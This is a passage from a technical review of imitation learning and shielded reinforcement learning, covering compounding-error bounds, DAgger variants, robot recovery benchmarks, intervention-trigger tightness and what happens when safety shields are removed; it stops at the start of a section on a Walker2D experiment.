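The standard way to copy an expert is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from compounding error can grow with the square of the time the policy is in control. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states *the expert visits*. Over $T$ steps, its expected total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

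$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. The chance that the policy leaves the expert's path at some point is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, the bound assumes the worst, which is the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, or at most $T$ in total. Multiplying the two gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

If the fallback has an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.1 over 10 steps and at most 1.6 over 40, so leaving it in control four times as long makes the bound sixteen times as large.

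Errors do grow this way in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input. One mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels it. At an error rate of 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives 0.055 expected mistakes over 10 steps and 0.80 over 40, so four times as many steps produce nearly fifteen times as many mistakes.

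However, a fall usually counts once per episode, not once per step. The extra chance of failure is then at most $T\varepsilon$, the chance of leaving the expert's path at all. In the example, this is 1% for 10 steps and 4% for 40. The quadratic penalty applies to harms that accumulate, such as time spent outside a safe region.

### DAgger and recoverability

Behaviour cloning trains on the expert's states, but the policy has to act in its own. DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, closes this gap by repeating a loop:

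1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task, and its mistakes take it into new states.
3. The expert supplies the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. The learner retrains on all the data so far, then returns to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions so that a poor learner wastes less time in states that a better one never reaches. After the last round, the researchers keep the policy that did best in validation. In the racing game, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

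The corresponding bound is linear in time:

$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the *learner* visits, and $u$ measures *recoverability*, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can get back on course quickly, $u$ is small. With $u=2$ and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.02 over 10 steps and 0.08 over 40. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

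For DAgger's guarantee, Ross and colleagues assume unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex training loss, meaning one with a single best solution. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, and the guarantee includes an additional constant. The error rate in the guarantee is that of the best single policy on all the states gathered during the loop. If the learner is too simple to copy the expert in all of those states, more rounds won't lower that rate.

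### Where the fallback starts and how long it stays

In these bounds, $T$ is the number of steps the fallback is in control, and the expert is the controller or person it learned from. Tightening the threshold can change $T$, but it also changes the states in which the fallback takes over. Both bounds assume that these starting states are the same in training and in use.

A small share of new starting states can matter more than a longer time in control. Suppose tightening makes 5% of handovers start in states the fallback's training never covered, while the other 95% match its training. The demonstrations put no limit on the fallback's errors in the unfamiliar 5%, so a worst-case bound must include the full cost at every step there. With the same error rate of 0.001 in the familiar states, the bound on the extra cost rises from 0.1 to about 0.6 over 10 steps, and from 1.6 to about 3.5 over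 40 steps.

These new states don't have to be dangerous. With a tight trigger, Daneshmand and colleagues' Go1 recovery controller could take over while the robot is nearly level but in full stride, moving at an unfamiliar speed even though its tilt is familiar.

Tightening the threshold can keep the fallback in control for longer, depending on the rule for handing control back. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, the fallback keeps control until the robot is predicted to stay clear of the trigger, which is harder when the trigger is stricter. If the fallback instead hands back control after a fixed number of steps, tightening doesn't lengthen any single takeover, though there may be more takeovers.

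DAgger can train a fallback to take over in unfamiliar states, but only if each training run starts from a state where the task policy actually handed over control. If the runs start elsewhere, the fallback learns to correct its own mistakes but not to handle the situations that the task policy leaves behind. Ross and Bagnell's *forward training* trains a separate policy for each time step, in order, on the states that the earlier policies lead to. A fallback likewise needs training on the states that the task policy leads to. If engineers change the threshold or retrain the task policy, those handover states change and the fallback's training states are out of date.

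### When more time in control adds no penalty

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard argument for interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary behaviour cloning can avoid the penalty if it trains with the *logarithmic loss*. This loss rewards the policy for giving high probability to the expert's recorded actions, and language models commonly train with it too. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, the shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

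$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $R$ is the largest total reward possible in an episode. The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound. If the reward is 1 for avoiding a fall and 0 otherwise, then $R=1$. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the learner's failure rate is at most 1.4 percentage points above the expert's, with 95% confidence, whether a recovery takes 10 steps or 40.

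The improvement comes from counting the episodes that contain errors. The older argument adds up the error rate at each step, which overcounts because errors often fall in the same few episodes. Suppose each episode has 40 steps and the policy disagrees with the expert on 0.1% of steps, all in 0.1% of the episodes. The older argument gives a bound of 4% on the share of episodes with mistakes, when the actual share is 0.1%. Using the actual share, the policy performs worse than the expert by at most 0.04 instead of 1.6. Foster and colleagues prove that training with the logarithmic loss limits the share of episodes containing any disagreement.

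The result depends on several conditions:

- **The expert is among the candidate policies.** If the learner can only approximate the expert's choice at each step, the error can again grow with time. A stricter condition on how closely some candidate matches the expert over whole episodes avoids this.
- **The policy uses the same parameters at every step.** A separate policy for each step has more to learn as the task gets longer, and the time penalty returns.
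- **The total reward has a fixed range.** If each step can earn up to 1, then $R$ equals the number of steps, and the bound grows linearly.

If the expert chooses partly at random, the bound shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations. It still doesn't depend on the number of steps if the total reward has a fixed range. If rewards accumulate at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the number of steps, and even interactive training can't avoid this in the worst case.

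In experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes did not noticeably increase the policy's shortfall. The shortfall did grow with length on a task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer sequences needing a more complex expert.

This weakens the argument that a fallback must get worse simply because it has control for longer. It does much less to address the concern about unfamiliar starting states, because the demonstrations and the test episodes start from the same distribution. The demonstrations also last as long as the task, so if a fallback learns from 10-step recoveries and then has to keep control for 40 steps, the theorem doesn't cover the last 30. The first condition can also fail. The Mario planner had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the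 future, while its copy used simple linear classifiers on features of the screen. Such classifiers probably couldn't have matched the planner exactly.

### Why continuous actions are harder

A policy can match an expert exactly when the only actions are a few buttons on a game controller, but a robot's motor command can take any value in a range, so outputting 3.01 instead of 3.00 is technically a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a case where the average size of the error shrinks towards zero with more data, but the policy still almost never matches the expert exactly. Ross and Bagnell's bound and Foster and colleagues' bound both depend on exact matches, so neither helps much when the expert is deterministic and its actions are continuous.

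Small differences can then grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away both with and without the expert in control. The learner has demonstrations but doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and it can't experiment. They prove that if the learned policy is "simple", then in at least one of these problems its error in use is at least a constant times

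$$1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n$$

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the scale of the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own states with $n$ demonstrations. A policy is simple if it responds smoothly to the current state, ignores earlier states, and has the same random variation everywhere. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 1.6 for 10 steps, 7 for 40 and 130 for 100.

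As a simplified example, suppose a robot should stay at position zero, but each step multiplies any deviation by 1.1 and, in one of two possible versions of the system, also reverses its direction. The demonstrations all stay at zero, so they don't show which version is the real one. A correction that cancels the deviation in one version more than doubles it in the other. If the policy takes over when the robot is away from zero, it is immediately in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover.

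Simchowitz and colleagues prove a worse result for some systems that are unstable without the expert. The error grows at least in proportion to $2^T$, again up to a ceiling, whatever learning method or type of policy is used. A standing robot that would fall without active control is unstable in this sense, though the theorem doesn't show that the error grows this fast for every such robot.

They also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning keeps error growth linear in time if the expert reliably damps out disturbances and its demonstrations are spread widely enough over the surrounding states. Adding random disturbances to the demonstrations is one way to get that spread. A fallback trained on recoveries from many poses and speeds should therefore cope better with a new threshold than one trained only on neat recoveries, even if both make equally few errors on their own training data.

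Validation on the expert's states may not detect the difference. In simulations of the stable construction, Simchowitz and colleagues found that validation error fell during training while the learned policies performed worse in use. Random actions eventually did better than any learned policy, because the system settled by itself. Committing to several actions at a time, or generating actions with a diffusion model, reduced the problem.

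These are worst cases. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions but showed no such growth, so exponential error in robot fallbacks is a risk to test for rather than assume.

### Six robot policies in disturbed states

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well robot policies continue a task from states that earlier actions have disturbed. Its 2,000 scenarios are split evenly between two simulated platforms, LIBERO and RoboTwin, with 200 on each platform set aside for testing. In each test, the simulator resets the scene and replays recorded actions up to a chosen *recovery point*. The policy then takes over with the original instruction and a full allowance of new steps. It has no memory of earlier events, much like a fallback that has just received control.

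Of the 200 LIBERO test scenarios, 127 come from runs in which the researchers added random noise to the arm's movements, 42 come from policies' own failed attempts, and 31 were created by human operators. The table compares success on the same tasks from the usual starting states and from the recovery points.

| Policy on LIBERO | Usual start | Recovery point |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
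| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |

All six policies succeed at least 85.17% of the time from the usual start, but none succeeds more than 64.40% of the time from the recovery points. UnifoLM has the highest success rate from the usual start but the fourth highest from the recovery points, so an engineer who chose a fallback by its ordinary success rate could easily pick the wrong one.

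The size of the drop partly results from how Li and colleagues selected the scenarios. Four of the six LIBERO policies each attempted every candidate scenario five times, and the researchers kept the scenarios with between 2 and 18 successes in the 20 attempts. This removed nearly all the easy cases, so the 30-point fall for π0.5 isn't an estimate of the fall at a typical handover.

The recovery points also resemble the handovers of a loose trigger more than those of a tight one. Annotators chose the last point at which a lasting deviation began, and discarded deviations that the policy later corrected by itself. A tight trigger would often fire during the discarded ones. The main comparison didn't vary any threshold, so it can't show whether tightening makes the policies fail more.

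The results also don't separate unfamiliar states from difficult ones. A dropped object can be both outside the training data and harder to pick up. Some of the results suggest that the states were often recoverable. When a person took over at the recovery point in 50 LIBERO scenarios, the task succeeded in 82% of them. On RoboTwin, policies retrying from their own failures succeeded only 15% to 20% of the time, while the best alternative policy for each group reached 58% to 70%. This comparison favours the alternatives, because the scenarios come from runs in which the original policy had already failed, and the best alternative was picked after seeing the results. It still gives a reason not to use a retry by the same policy as the fallback.

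Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022) give a cleaner example of unfamiliarity in *Back to the Manifold*. They taught a real robot arm to handle a small cylinder by copying human demonstrations, then pushed the arm away from the positions it had seen. The cloned policy failed on its own, but completed the task when the researchers added a recovery policy that moved the arm towards positions more common in the training data. The push moved the arm but not the objects, so the failure more likely came from unfamiliarity than from the task itself being disrupted. The method relies on the surroundings staying the same, and moving the arm back to a familiar position wouldn't pick up a dropped object.

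### Are earlier states simply easier?

The main objection to this argument is that earlier handovers usually make the fallback's task easier. A robot that has tilted by 5 degrees is easier to stabilise than one that has tilted by 15, and this could outweigh any lack of practice the fallback has at 5 degrees.

Li and colleagues' *Reversion* experiment supports the objection. When they had π0.5 take control 30 steps before the recovery point, its success rate on LIBERO rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. Its training hadn't changed, so the earlier states were easier for it overall, however unfamiliar they were. A similar change on RoboTwin raised the success rate of another policy, X-VLA, from 49.8% to 54.5%.

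But a lasting deviation followed in every scenario in this test. The experiment therefore covers episodes that both a loose trigger and a tight one would catch. It leaves out episodes in which only the tight trigger fires and the task policy would have recovered on its own.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that waiting to intervene can help. They trained a separate correction policy that takes control for 30 steps and then hands back to π0.5. The success rate was 71.2% when this policy took over at the recovery point in every episode, and 75.5% when it took over only after a monitor raised an alarm. The monitor was trained to treat every frame from the recovery point onward as trouble, so any real improvement must come from episodes where the alarm came late or not at all. When a human took over instead, the success rate was 82% for immediate takeover and 88% after an alarm,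 a difference of three scenarios out of 50. Both differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

Recovery can be harder earlier in a task. Being-H0.5 recovered in 42.4% of the LIBERO scenarios where the arm was badly positioned while approaching an object, and in 62.6% of those where it was badly positioned while placing one. The stage of a task isn't the same as the distance from failure, but a trigger that fires sooner may well hand over control at a stage the fallback handles worse.

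The recoverability bound makes it possible to compare ease with unfamiliarity. Counting each failure once, the fallback's average failure rate $\bar f(\tau)$ at threshold $\tau$ satisfies

$$\bar f(\tau)\ \le\ \bar f^{*}(\tau)+u(\tau)\,T(\tau)\,\varepsilon(\tau)$$

where $\bar f^{*}$ is the failure rate of the expert that the fallback learned from, starting in the same handover states. Tightening usually lowers $\bar f^{*}$ because the states are milder. It often lowers $u$ as well, since a wrong action does less harm when there is more room to correct it. But it can raise the error rate $\varepsilon$ through unfamiliarity, and it may raise $T$ by keeping the fallback in control for longer.

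This example uses invented numbers and treats the bound as the actual failure rate. At a late handover, the expert fails 8% of the time, $u$ is 0.5, and the fallback has control for 10 steps with an error rate of 0.002. The fallback fails 9% of the time. At an early handover, the expert fails 1% of the time and $u$ is 0.1, but the fallback has control for 40 steps. Its error rate could rise tenfold, to 0.02, before it failed as often as in the late handover. For episodes that would reach the late trigger anyway, an early handover can therefore be safer even if unfamiliar states make the fallback's error rate much higher.

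The result changes if most of the early alarms were unnecessary. Suppose only one in ten of those episodes would have reached the late trigger, and the rest would have ended safely. Waiting then leads to failure in 0.9% of them. Handing over early leads to failure in at least 1%, even if the fallback copies the expert perfectly, and in 5% if the fallback's error rate is 0.01. Mild states are easier for the fallback, and often for the task policy too.

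Having the fallback take over earlier, when recovery is easier, should therefore be safer if danger usually gets worse once it appears and the fallback has practised in states like the early ones. Digit's recovery from pushes while standing probably fits this description.

The harm from unfamiliar states is more likely to outweigh the benefit of taking over earlier when most early warnings would resolve without intervention and the fallback was trained mainly on near-failures. The risk is greater when the fallback must continuously control an unstable system, because a small error in the first few steps may grow before the system returns to states like those in the fallback's training. In such a system, even a gentle handover can go wrong if the fallback corrects in the wrong direction.

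## What early intervention removes from the training data

When engineers train a task policy with the overseer already in place, early intervention gives the policy little practice at recovering from serious trouble. This does little harm while the overseer stays in place and always acts in time. It becomes dangerous when engineers remove the overseer or loosen its threshold, or when trouble develops too fast for the overseer to respond.

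Early intervention can also make large deviations rarer, because the policy gets more practice at correcting small ones, yet still raise the overall failure rate. In an invented example, a car learns to stay in its lane from a driver who takes over whenever it drifts a metre from the centre. Driving alone, it drifts that far on 5% of trips and leaves the road on a tenth of those, so 0.5% of trips fail. A second car learns from a driver who takes over at 30 cm. It drifts a metre on only 2% of trips, but it has never practised recovering from that distance and leaves the road half the time, so 1% of trips fail.

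The car trained by the cautious driver is the more dangerous one. But if the extra practice near the centre had cut one-metre drifts to 0.5% of trips, its failure rate would have been 0.25%, and it would have been the safer car.

### Who calls in the expert

In *interactive imitation learning*, the task policy is a learner, and the fallback during training is the expert it copies, usually a person. DAgger, the method from the previous section, can leave the learner in control while the expert only supplies the correct actions. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* why this works badly with people. A half-trained learner may crash, and people steer poorly when the vehicle doesn't respond to them.

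DAgger can also choose at random, at each step, whether to carry out the expert's action or the learner's. To a human driver, this feels like a delay in the controls. Giving the expert a larger share of the steps makes training safer, but if the expert controls every step, the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning and the learner's own mistakes never lead to new training states. The same happens when the intervention trigger is so tight that the expert never hands back control.

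SafeDAgger calls in the expert when the learner is likely to disagree with it. As *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes, a second model predicts whether the learner's action would fall within a set margin of the expert's, and the learner keeps control only if the prediction is that it would. When the margin is wide, the expert takes over only where the learner is about to do something clearly different, so the new data concentrate on large errors. Tightening the margin brings the expert in before the learner has strayed far, and the data come to resemble the original demonstrations.

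Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that disagreement is also a poor guide to danger. A robot gripper can move through open air very differently from the expert without doing any harm, but a small difference can ruin a grasp. A margin narrow enough to catch the bad grasp therefore also interrupts many harmless movements.

**HG-DAgger** leaves the decision to the human. The learner drives until the expert thinks the car has entered an unsafe state. The expert then takes over, brings the car back to safety without interruption and returns control. Each round adds only these stretches of expert control to the training data:

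$$\mathcal D_i=\{(o_t,\pi_H(x_t)) : x_t\notin\mathcal P\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the car, $o_t$ is the part the learner can observe, and $\pi_H$ is the expert. The *permitted set* $\mathcal P$ contains the states the expert considers safe. A more nervous expert has a smaller permitted set and takes over more often, but from milder states, so the data grow faster but include fewer recoveries from serious trouble.

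Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a task where a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All the learners started with 10,000 recorded expert actions and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the behaviour-cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle in about a kilometre. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The test was too short to settle much, but it supports letting the learner get into some trouble before the human steps in to prevent a crash.

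They also measured the learner's *doubt*, which is how much its component neural networks disagreed about what to do. In simulation, they started the trained learner from similar positions with doubt either below or above a threshold. Above it, the learner collided 12 times as often per metre and left the road 20 times as often. Unfamiliar states may also be harder, so doubt doesn't measure missing practice alone. Kelly and colleagues expect unfamiliarity and risk to go together, because an expert avoids risky states when possible and so records few examples there.

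The threshold was the average doubt at the moment of takeover, calculated from the last quarter of the human's interventions. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a future system could use it to decide when to hand control to a safer controller. A human who took over earlier would probably produce a lower average, so caution during training could also tighten the threshold used in deployment.

**ThriftyDAgger** triggers human intervention automatically, so one person can look after several robots without watching them all. The trigger fires if either of two scores is too high. *Novelty* is how much several versions of the policy disagree, a rough measure of its uncertainty. *Risk* is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task, with later success counting for less. Hoque and colleagues added the risk score because a familiar step can still be difficult, such as placing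 an object on a shelf without disturbing its neighbours.

Engineers set a budget for how often the robot may call for help, and the method calculates the thresholds from it. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the score that only 1% of the robot's past states exceed. Since either score can trigger a handover, between 1% and 2% of those states would trigger one. A budget of 10% tightens both thresholds, so many states that are only slightly unusual or risky also trigger handovers.

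A fixed budget can also tighten the threshold as training goes on. If the robot improves and its risk scores fall, the riskiest 1% of its past states become less risky than before, so the threshold falls too. The human may then intervene just as often, but for increasingly minor problems.

The human keeps control until the learner's actions closely match the human's and the risk falls below the median risk of the robot's past states. This rule is stricter than the rule for taking over and prevents rapid switching. The recordings can therefore also contain a good deal of ordinary work after the recovery.

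The task policy learns only from what the human does. The robot's own actions, including the ones that lead to failure, help train the risk estimate. Tightening the trigger could therefore weaken both, because the policy would be trained on fewer recoveries from serious errors and the risk estimate on fewer failures. Having fewer recovery examples matters less if the human remains on call. When Hoque and colleagues kept the trigger and the human in place after training, the robots completed every trial of a simulated peg-insertion task and a physical cable-routing task.

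### When corrections go on too long

The training data also depend on when the expert returns control to the robot. Wang and Kantor (2026) point out in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that a long correction may carry the robot far from the states its own policy would reach. If a person takes over an arm that is slightly off course and then finishes half the task, the recording contains a short recovery followed by a long ordinary demonstration. Even so, Wang and Kantor note that methods in which the human decides when to intervene tend to work well in practice.

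Their own method adds the missing recoveries afterwards, with no further work from the expert. It estimates how far the policy tends to stray, generates new states at about that distance from the recorded corrections, and computes short paths back. In their experiments, the expert was a path-planning program that took over when the robot was close to a collision or had stalled, and returned control after completing part of its plan.

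A late trigger can also leave a gap in the data. In one task, a simulated arm had to reach an engine lever through a narrow, cluttered space. The policy succeeded in 58.0% of attempts after training on 500 demonstrations, and HG-DAgger left it at 57.4% after one round of corrections and 58.1% after two. Most failures were collisions in the first second, so few corrections covered them. An earlier trigger might have yielded more useful data. With the generated recoveries, success rose to 68.8% and 63.4%, but the standard errors were between 4 and 6 points, so the true improvement could be much smaller.

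A second task, with a three-jointed arm moving in a plane, gives better evidence about which recoveries a policy needs. Wang and Kantor repeated the whole training process five times. HG-DAgger raised the success rate from 68.0% to 79.9% in the first round and to 87.3% by the fifth. Adding the calibrated recoveries improved on HG-DAgger by 2.8 points on average.

They also tried adding recoveries at fixed distances, measured in multiples of the arm's typical movement in one step. The best spread shrank as the policy improved. After the first round, recoveries generated with a spread of 8 steps gave a success rate of 83.9%, well above HG-DAgger alone. By the fifth round, a spread of 4 gave 89.2%, while a spread of 16 gave 84.8%, which was worse than adding no recoveries.

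Practice at getting out of serious trouble helps a policy most when it still gets into such trouble. If the policy rarely strays, intervening early may remove examples it would hardly have used. The case against early intervention is therefore weaker late in training, provided the policy stays as reliable when it works alone and conditions don't change.

### Training only on takeovers

A policy needs to practise ordinary work as well as near-failures. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *RoboRecover*, measured what happens when a policy learns from takeovers and stops practising ordinary work. The team started with one version of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It had already learned from 2,520 demonstrations of simulated household tasks.

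The researchers ran this policy on ten kinds of task at up to five levels of difficulty and collected 629 failures. An annotator marked the short interval in each failure when things began to go wrong. For the training failures, a human operator took over at ten randomly chosen moments within that interval and tried to finish the task. The operator succeeded in 88.8% of attempts, so most of these states were recoverable. The final training set contained 2,320 successful takeovers.

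They compared several ways of continuing to train the same policy, each with the same number of updates. One group trained only on the original demonstrations, which separates the effect of the takeovers from that of extra training. They then tested each version three times on each of 384 new failures, starting from the middle of the marked interval, and once from each of 437 normal starts. An attempt succeeded if the robot finished within 1,200 steps (one minute).

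| Further training | Recovery from new failures, levels 1–3 | Success from normal starts, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Takeovers only | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Equal mix of both | 45.3% | 27.5% |

Training on takeovers more than doubled the recovery rate, while extra training alone barely changed it. But success from normal starts fell by 30 points. Mixing in demonstrations reversed nearly half of that drop and also reduced the improvement in recovery.

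Part of the loss comes from speed. The operator used a 3D mouse that limited the arm's speed, while the original demonstrations, made with virtual-reality controllers, often exceeded that limit. The policy copied the slower movements. When it succeeded from a normal start, it typically took 1.77 times as long as an average demonstration, compared with 1.00 for the original policy. It ran out of time in 73.5% of attempts, up from 42.8%.

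Li and colleagues can't distinguish slow attempts from those in which the robot got stuck, but their figures suggest that more time wouldn't have closed the gap. The takeover-trained policy had succeeded in 11.2% of attempts after 800 steps and gained only 2.8 percentage points in the next 400. If most of the remaining attempts had been progressing slowly, more of them should have finished in that time.

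The result for normal starts is less certain than the one for recovery. Li and colleagues treat it as exploratory, and they chose the 1,200-step limit after seeing some of the results. A stricter limit set in advance, 1.1 times the average demonstration length, makes the takeover-trained policy look even worse, with a success rate of 0.5% against 33.6%. It also nearly removes the benefit of mixing in demonstrations, which gives a success rate of only 2.7%. All the takeovers came from one operator, and each version was trained only once.

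A policy that learns only from failures may be a good fallback for a loose trigger, which activates it when something has clearly gone wrong. A tight trigger would activate it during work that still looks normal, where this kind of policy did badly in the study. At 154 of the level 1–3 failures, the original policy never recovered in three attempts, while the takeover-trained policy succeeded 46.8% of the time. At 24 others, the original policy recovered every time, while the takeover-trained policy succeeded 79.2% of the time.

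Choosing those 24 failures because the original policy did well on them exaggerates its advantage. The version with extra demonstrations is a fairer comparison, and it succeeded 86.1% of the time on the same 24. That is five more successes out of 72 attempts than the takeover-trained policy had, which is weak evidence that the takeover-trained policy would disrupt episodes that were going to recover anyway.

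Li and colleagues didn't vary the timing of the takeovers, which all began around the onset of failure. Recordings from a tighter trigger would include more ordinary work. Training on them might preserve more of the policy's normal performance and teach it less about recovery, but this experiment can't show by how much.

### Snakes without their shields

In shielded reinforcement learning, the learner gets no penalty for an action that the shield never lets it take. Suppose a learner has found that it usually loses 2 points when it turns left. The shield has always blocked the right turn, so the learner's estimate for that turn is still close to zero. If engineers remove the shield, the learner turns right because that estimate is higher, and it crashes.

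Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all its own apples first or by making the other snake crash into it. At each crossing, the shield looked 15 steps ahead and calculated the lowest achievable risk of a collision for each corridor. It blocked any corridor whose risk exceeded a set limit. If every corridor exceeded the limit, it allowed only the safest.

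The learner used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action and the policy usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The researchers trained one version without a shield and another behind a strict shield with a risk limit of 1%. Two more had what the researchers call *informed* shields, which gave the learner a 100-point penalty for every blocked action, the same as for losing a game. One informed shield used the 1% limit and the other a loose limit of 50%.

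They then played 1,000 games with each trained policy alone, and 1,000 more with the strict shield. These are the wins for a snake whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

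The policy trained without a shield won the most games and had the fewest collisions when run without one. Adding the shield after training gave it only 43 more wins, compared with 208 for the policy trained behind the strict shield, which depended much more on the shield. With the shield in place, all four policies did about equally well, and the remaining differences could be due to chance.

Training with the shield also led all three shielded versions of the snake to concentrate on cutting off the other snake and pay less attention to eating apples at a safe distance. This is dangerous once the shield is gone, because the snake keeps entering risky positions and has little practice at getting out of them. In the two-car example, early intervention made serious trouble rarer, but here it probably made such trouble more common, because the shield had prevented most of the bad consequences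 of taking risks.

Penalties reduced the problem without solving it, and they worked better with the tighter threshold. The strict informed shield led to 35 more wins in unshielded play than the loose one, but with only one reported policy per setting, that difference could easily come from variation between training runs. A second snake, rewarded mainly for eating apples, showed a similar pattern. The strict shield's penalties clearly reduced its later collisions, while the loose shield's left it about as unsafe as a snake trained without penalties.

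A likely reason is that, when blocked actions are penalised, a tighter threshold marks more actions as dangerous. The learner loses the experience of taking those actions but receives a penalty for each one it attempts. Tightening the threshold can therefore add or remove information about danger, depending on whether the learner receives a signal showing which actions the overseer blocked.

Penalizing a blocked action still teaches the learner much less than experiencing the consequences would. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may come too early, several moves before a possible crash, which makes it harder for the learner to identify the danger. The learner also never sees the positions that follow a blocked move, so it can't learn how to escape from them. And if every available action brings a penalty, the learner can't tell from the penalties which action is best. Wagener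 and colleagues suspected that this happened with their simulated running robot.

### When a shield helps after it is gone

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) got a much more favourable result. They tested a shield in six small grid worlds where the agent couldn't fully observe its surroundings. In one, it had to reach an exit while avoiding a faster robot, and in another it had to cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it was. The shield allowed only actions after which the agent could still be certain of avoiding failure and eventually reaching the goal.

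The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely if they came before high rewards. Some had no shield, while others trained with one for 1,000 episodes, after which the researchers either switched it off at once or phased it out by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. During the phase-out, the agent sometimes took an unsafe action and learned from the result.

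After training, the agents that had never had a shield committed an average of 1,023 violations across the six worlds. Those whose shield was removed suddenly committed 502, and those whose shield was removed gradually committed 5. During training, the three groups committed 3,153, 1,867 and 27 violations respectively.

Even the sudden removal halved later violations, but the shielded snakes did worse than the unshielded one. The most likely explanation is that the unshielded learners in the two studies were very different. The unshielded snake regularly received points for apples and learned to win 87% of its games. Rewards were rare in the grid worlds. An unshielded agent acting at random reached the exit about 1% of the time in the pursuit world, and in the maze it crashed after about 12 steps on average.

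The shield gave these agents experience of success, which they badly lacked. In the maze, a shielded agent acting at random couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. An unshielded agent had plenty of failures to learn from, but it seldom got far enough to learn what worked. When Carr and colleagues made all six worlds fully observable, the unshielded agents quickly learned the best policy in each. This supports the explanation, because a shield helps an agent less when the agent can find the goal without it.

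The tests also measured different things. Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield and tested the policy as it was. The agents in the grid worlds kept training for up to 4,000 episodes after the shield's removal began, so they had time to learn some of what it had kept them from experiencing. After a sudden removal, violations still occurred in about 47% of the remaining training episodes, compared with 63% for agents that had trained without a shield throughout. Carr and colleagues themselves expect an agent to be too reliant on its shield if the shield is removed all at once.

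The learning methods may also have contributed. REINFORCE makes successful actions more likely, which makes the actions that the shield used to block less likely. Deep Q-learning compares estimates of each action's value, and its estimate for a blocked action can stay too high however often the alternatives succeed. But the grid-world results held broadly for several learning methods, including deep Q-learning, so the choice of method is unlikely to be the main reason.

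Gradual removal worked far better than sudden removal, but there is some doubt about why. The agents made only 27 violations during training, averaged over the six worlds, which gave them few mistakes from which to learn what is dangerous. They may have learned reliable routes to the goal while the shield was active, and the slow transition may have kept them on those routes as the dangerous actions became available. If so, they were safe mainly because they rarely came close to failure, and they could still do badly if something pushed them off course. Starting the trained agents from near-failure states would test this. Phasing out the shield in Snake would help to show whether the method also works when the learner's usual style of play keeps taking it into danger.

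## Experiments that vary trigger tightness and fallback quality

Few experiments vary both how early the overseer intervenes and how good the fallback is. In the most complete one, Daneshmand and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot, Walker2D, to walk, using triggers of different tightness and recovery controllers of different quality. With a good recovery controller and a well-designed trigger, tightening the trigger reduced falls by about two-thirds. With a worse recovery controller and the same tight trigger, the robot fell three times as often as it did with no recovery controller.

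### How the Walker2D experiment worked

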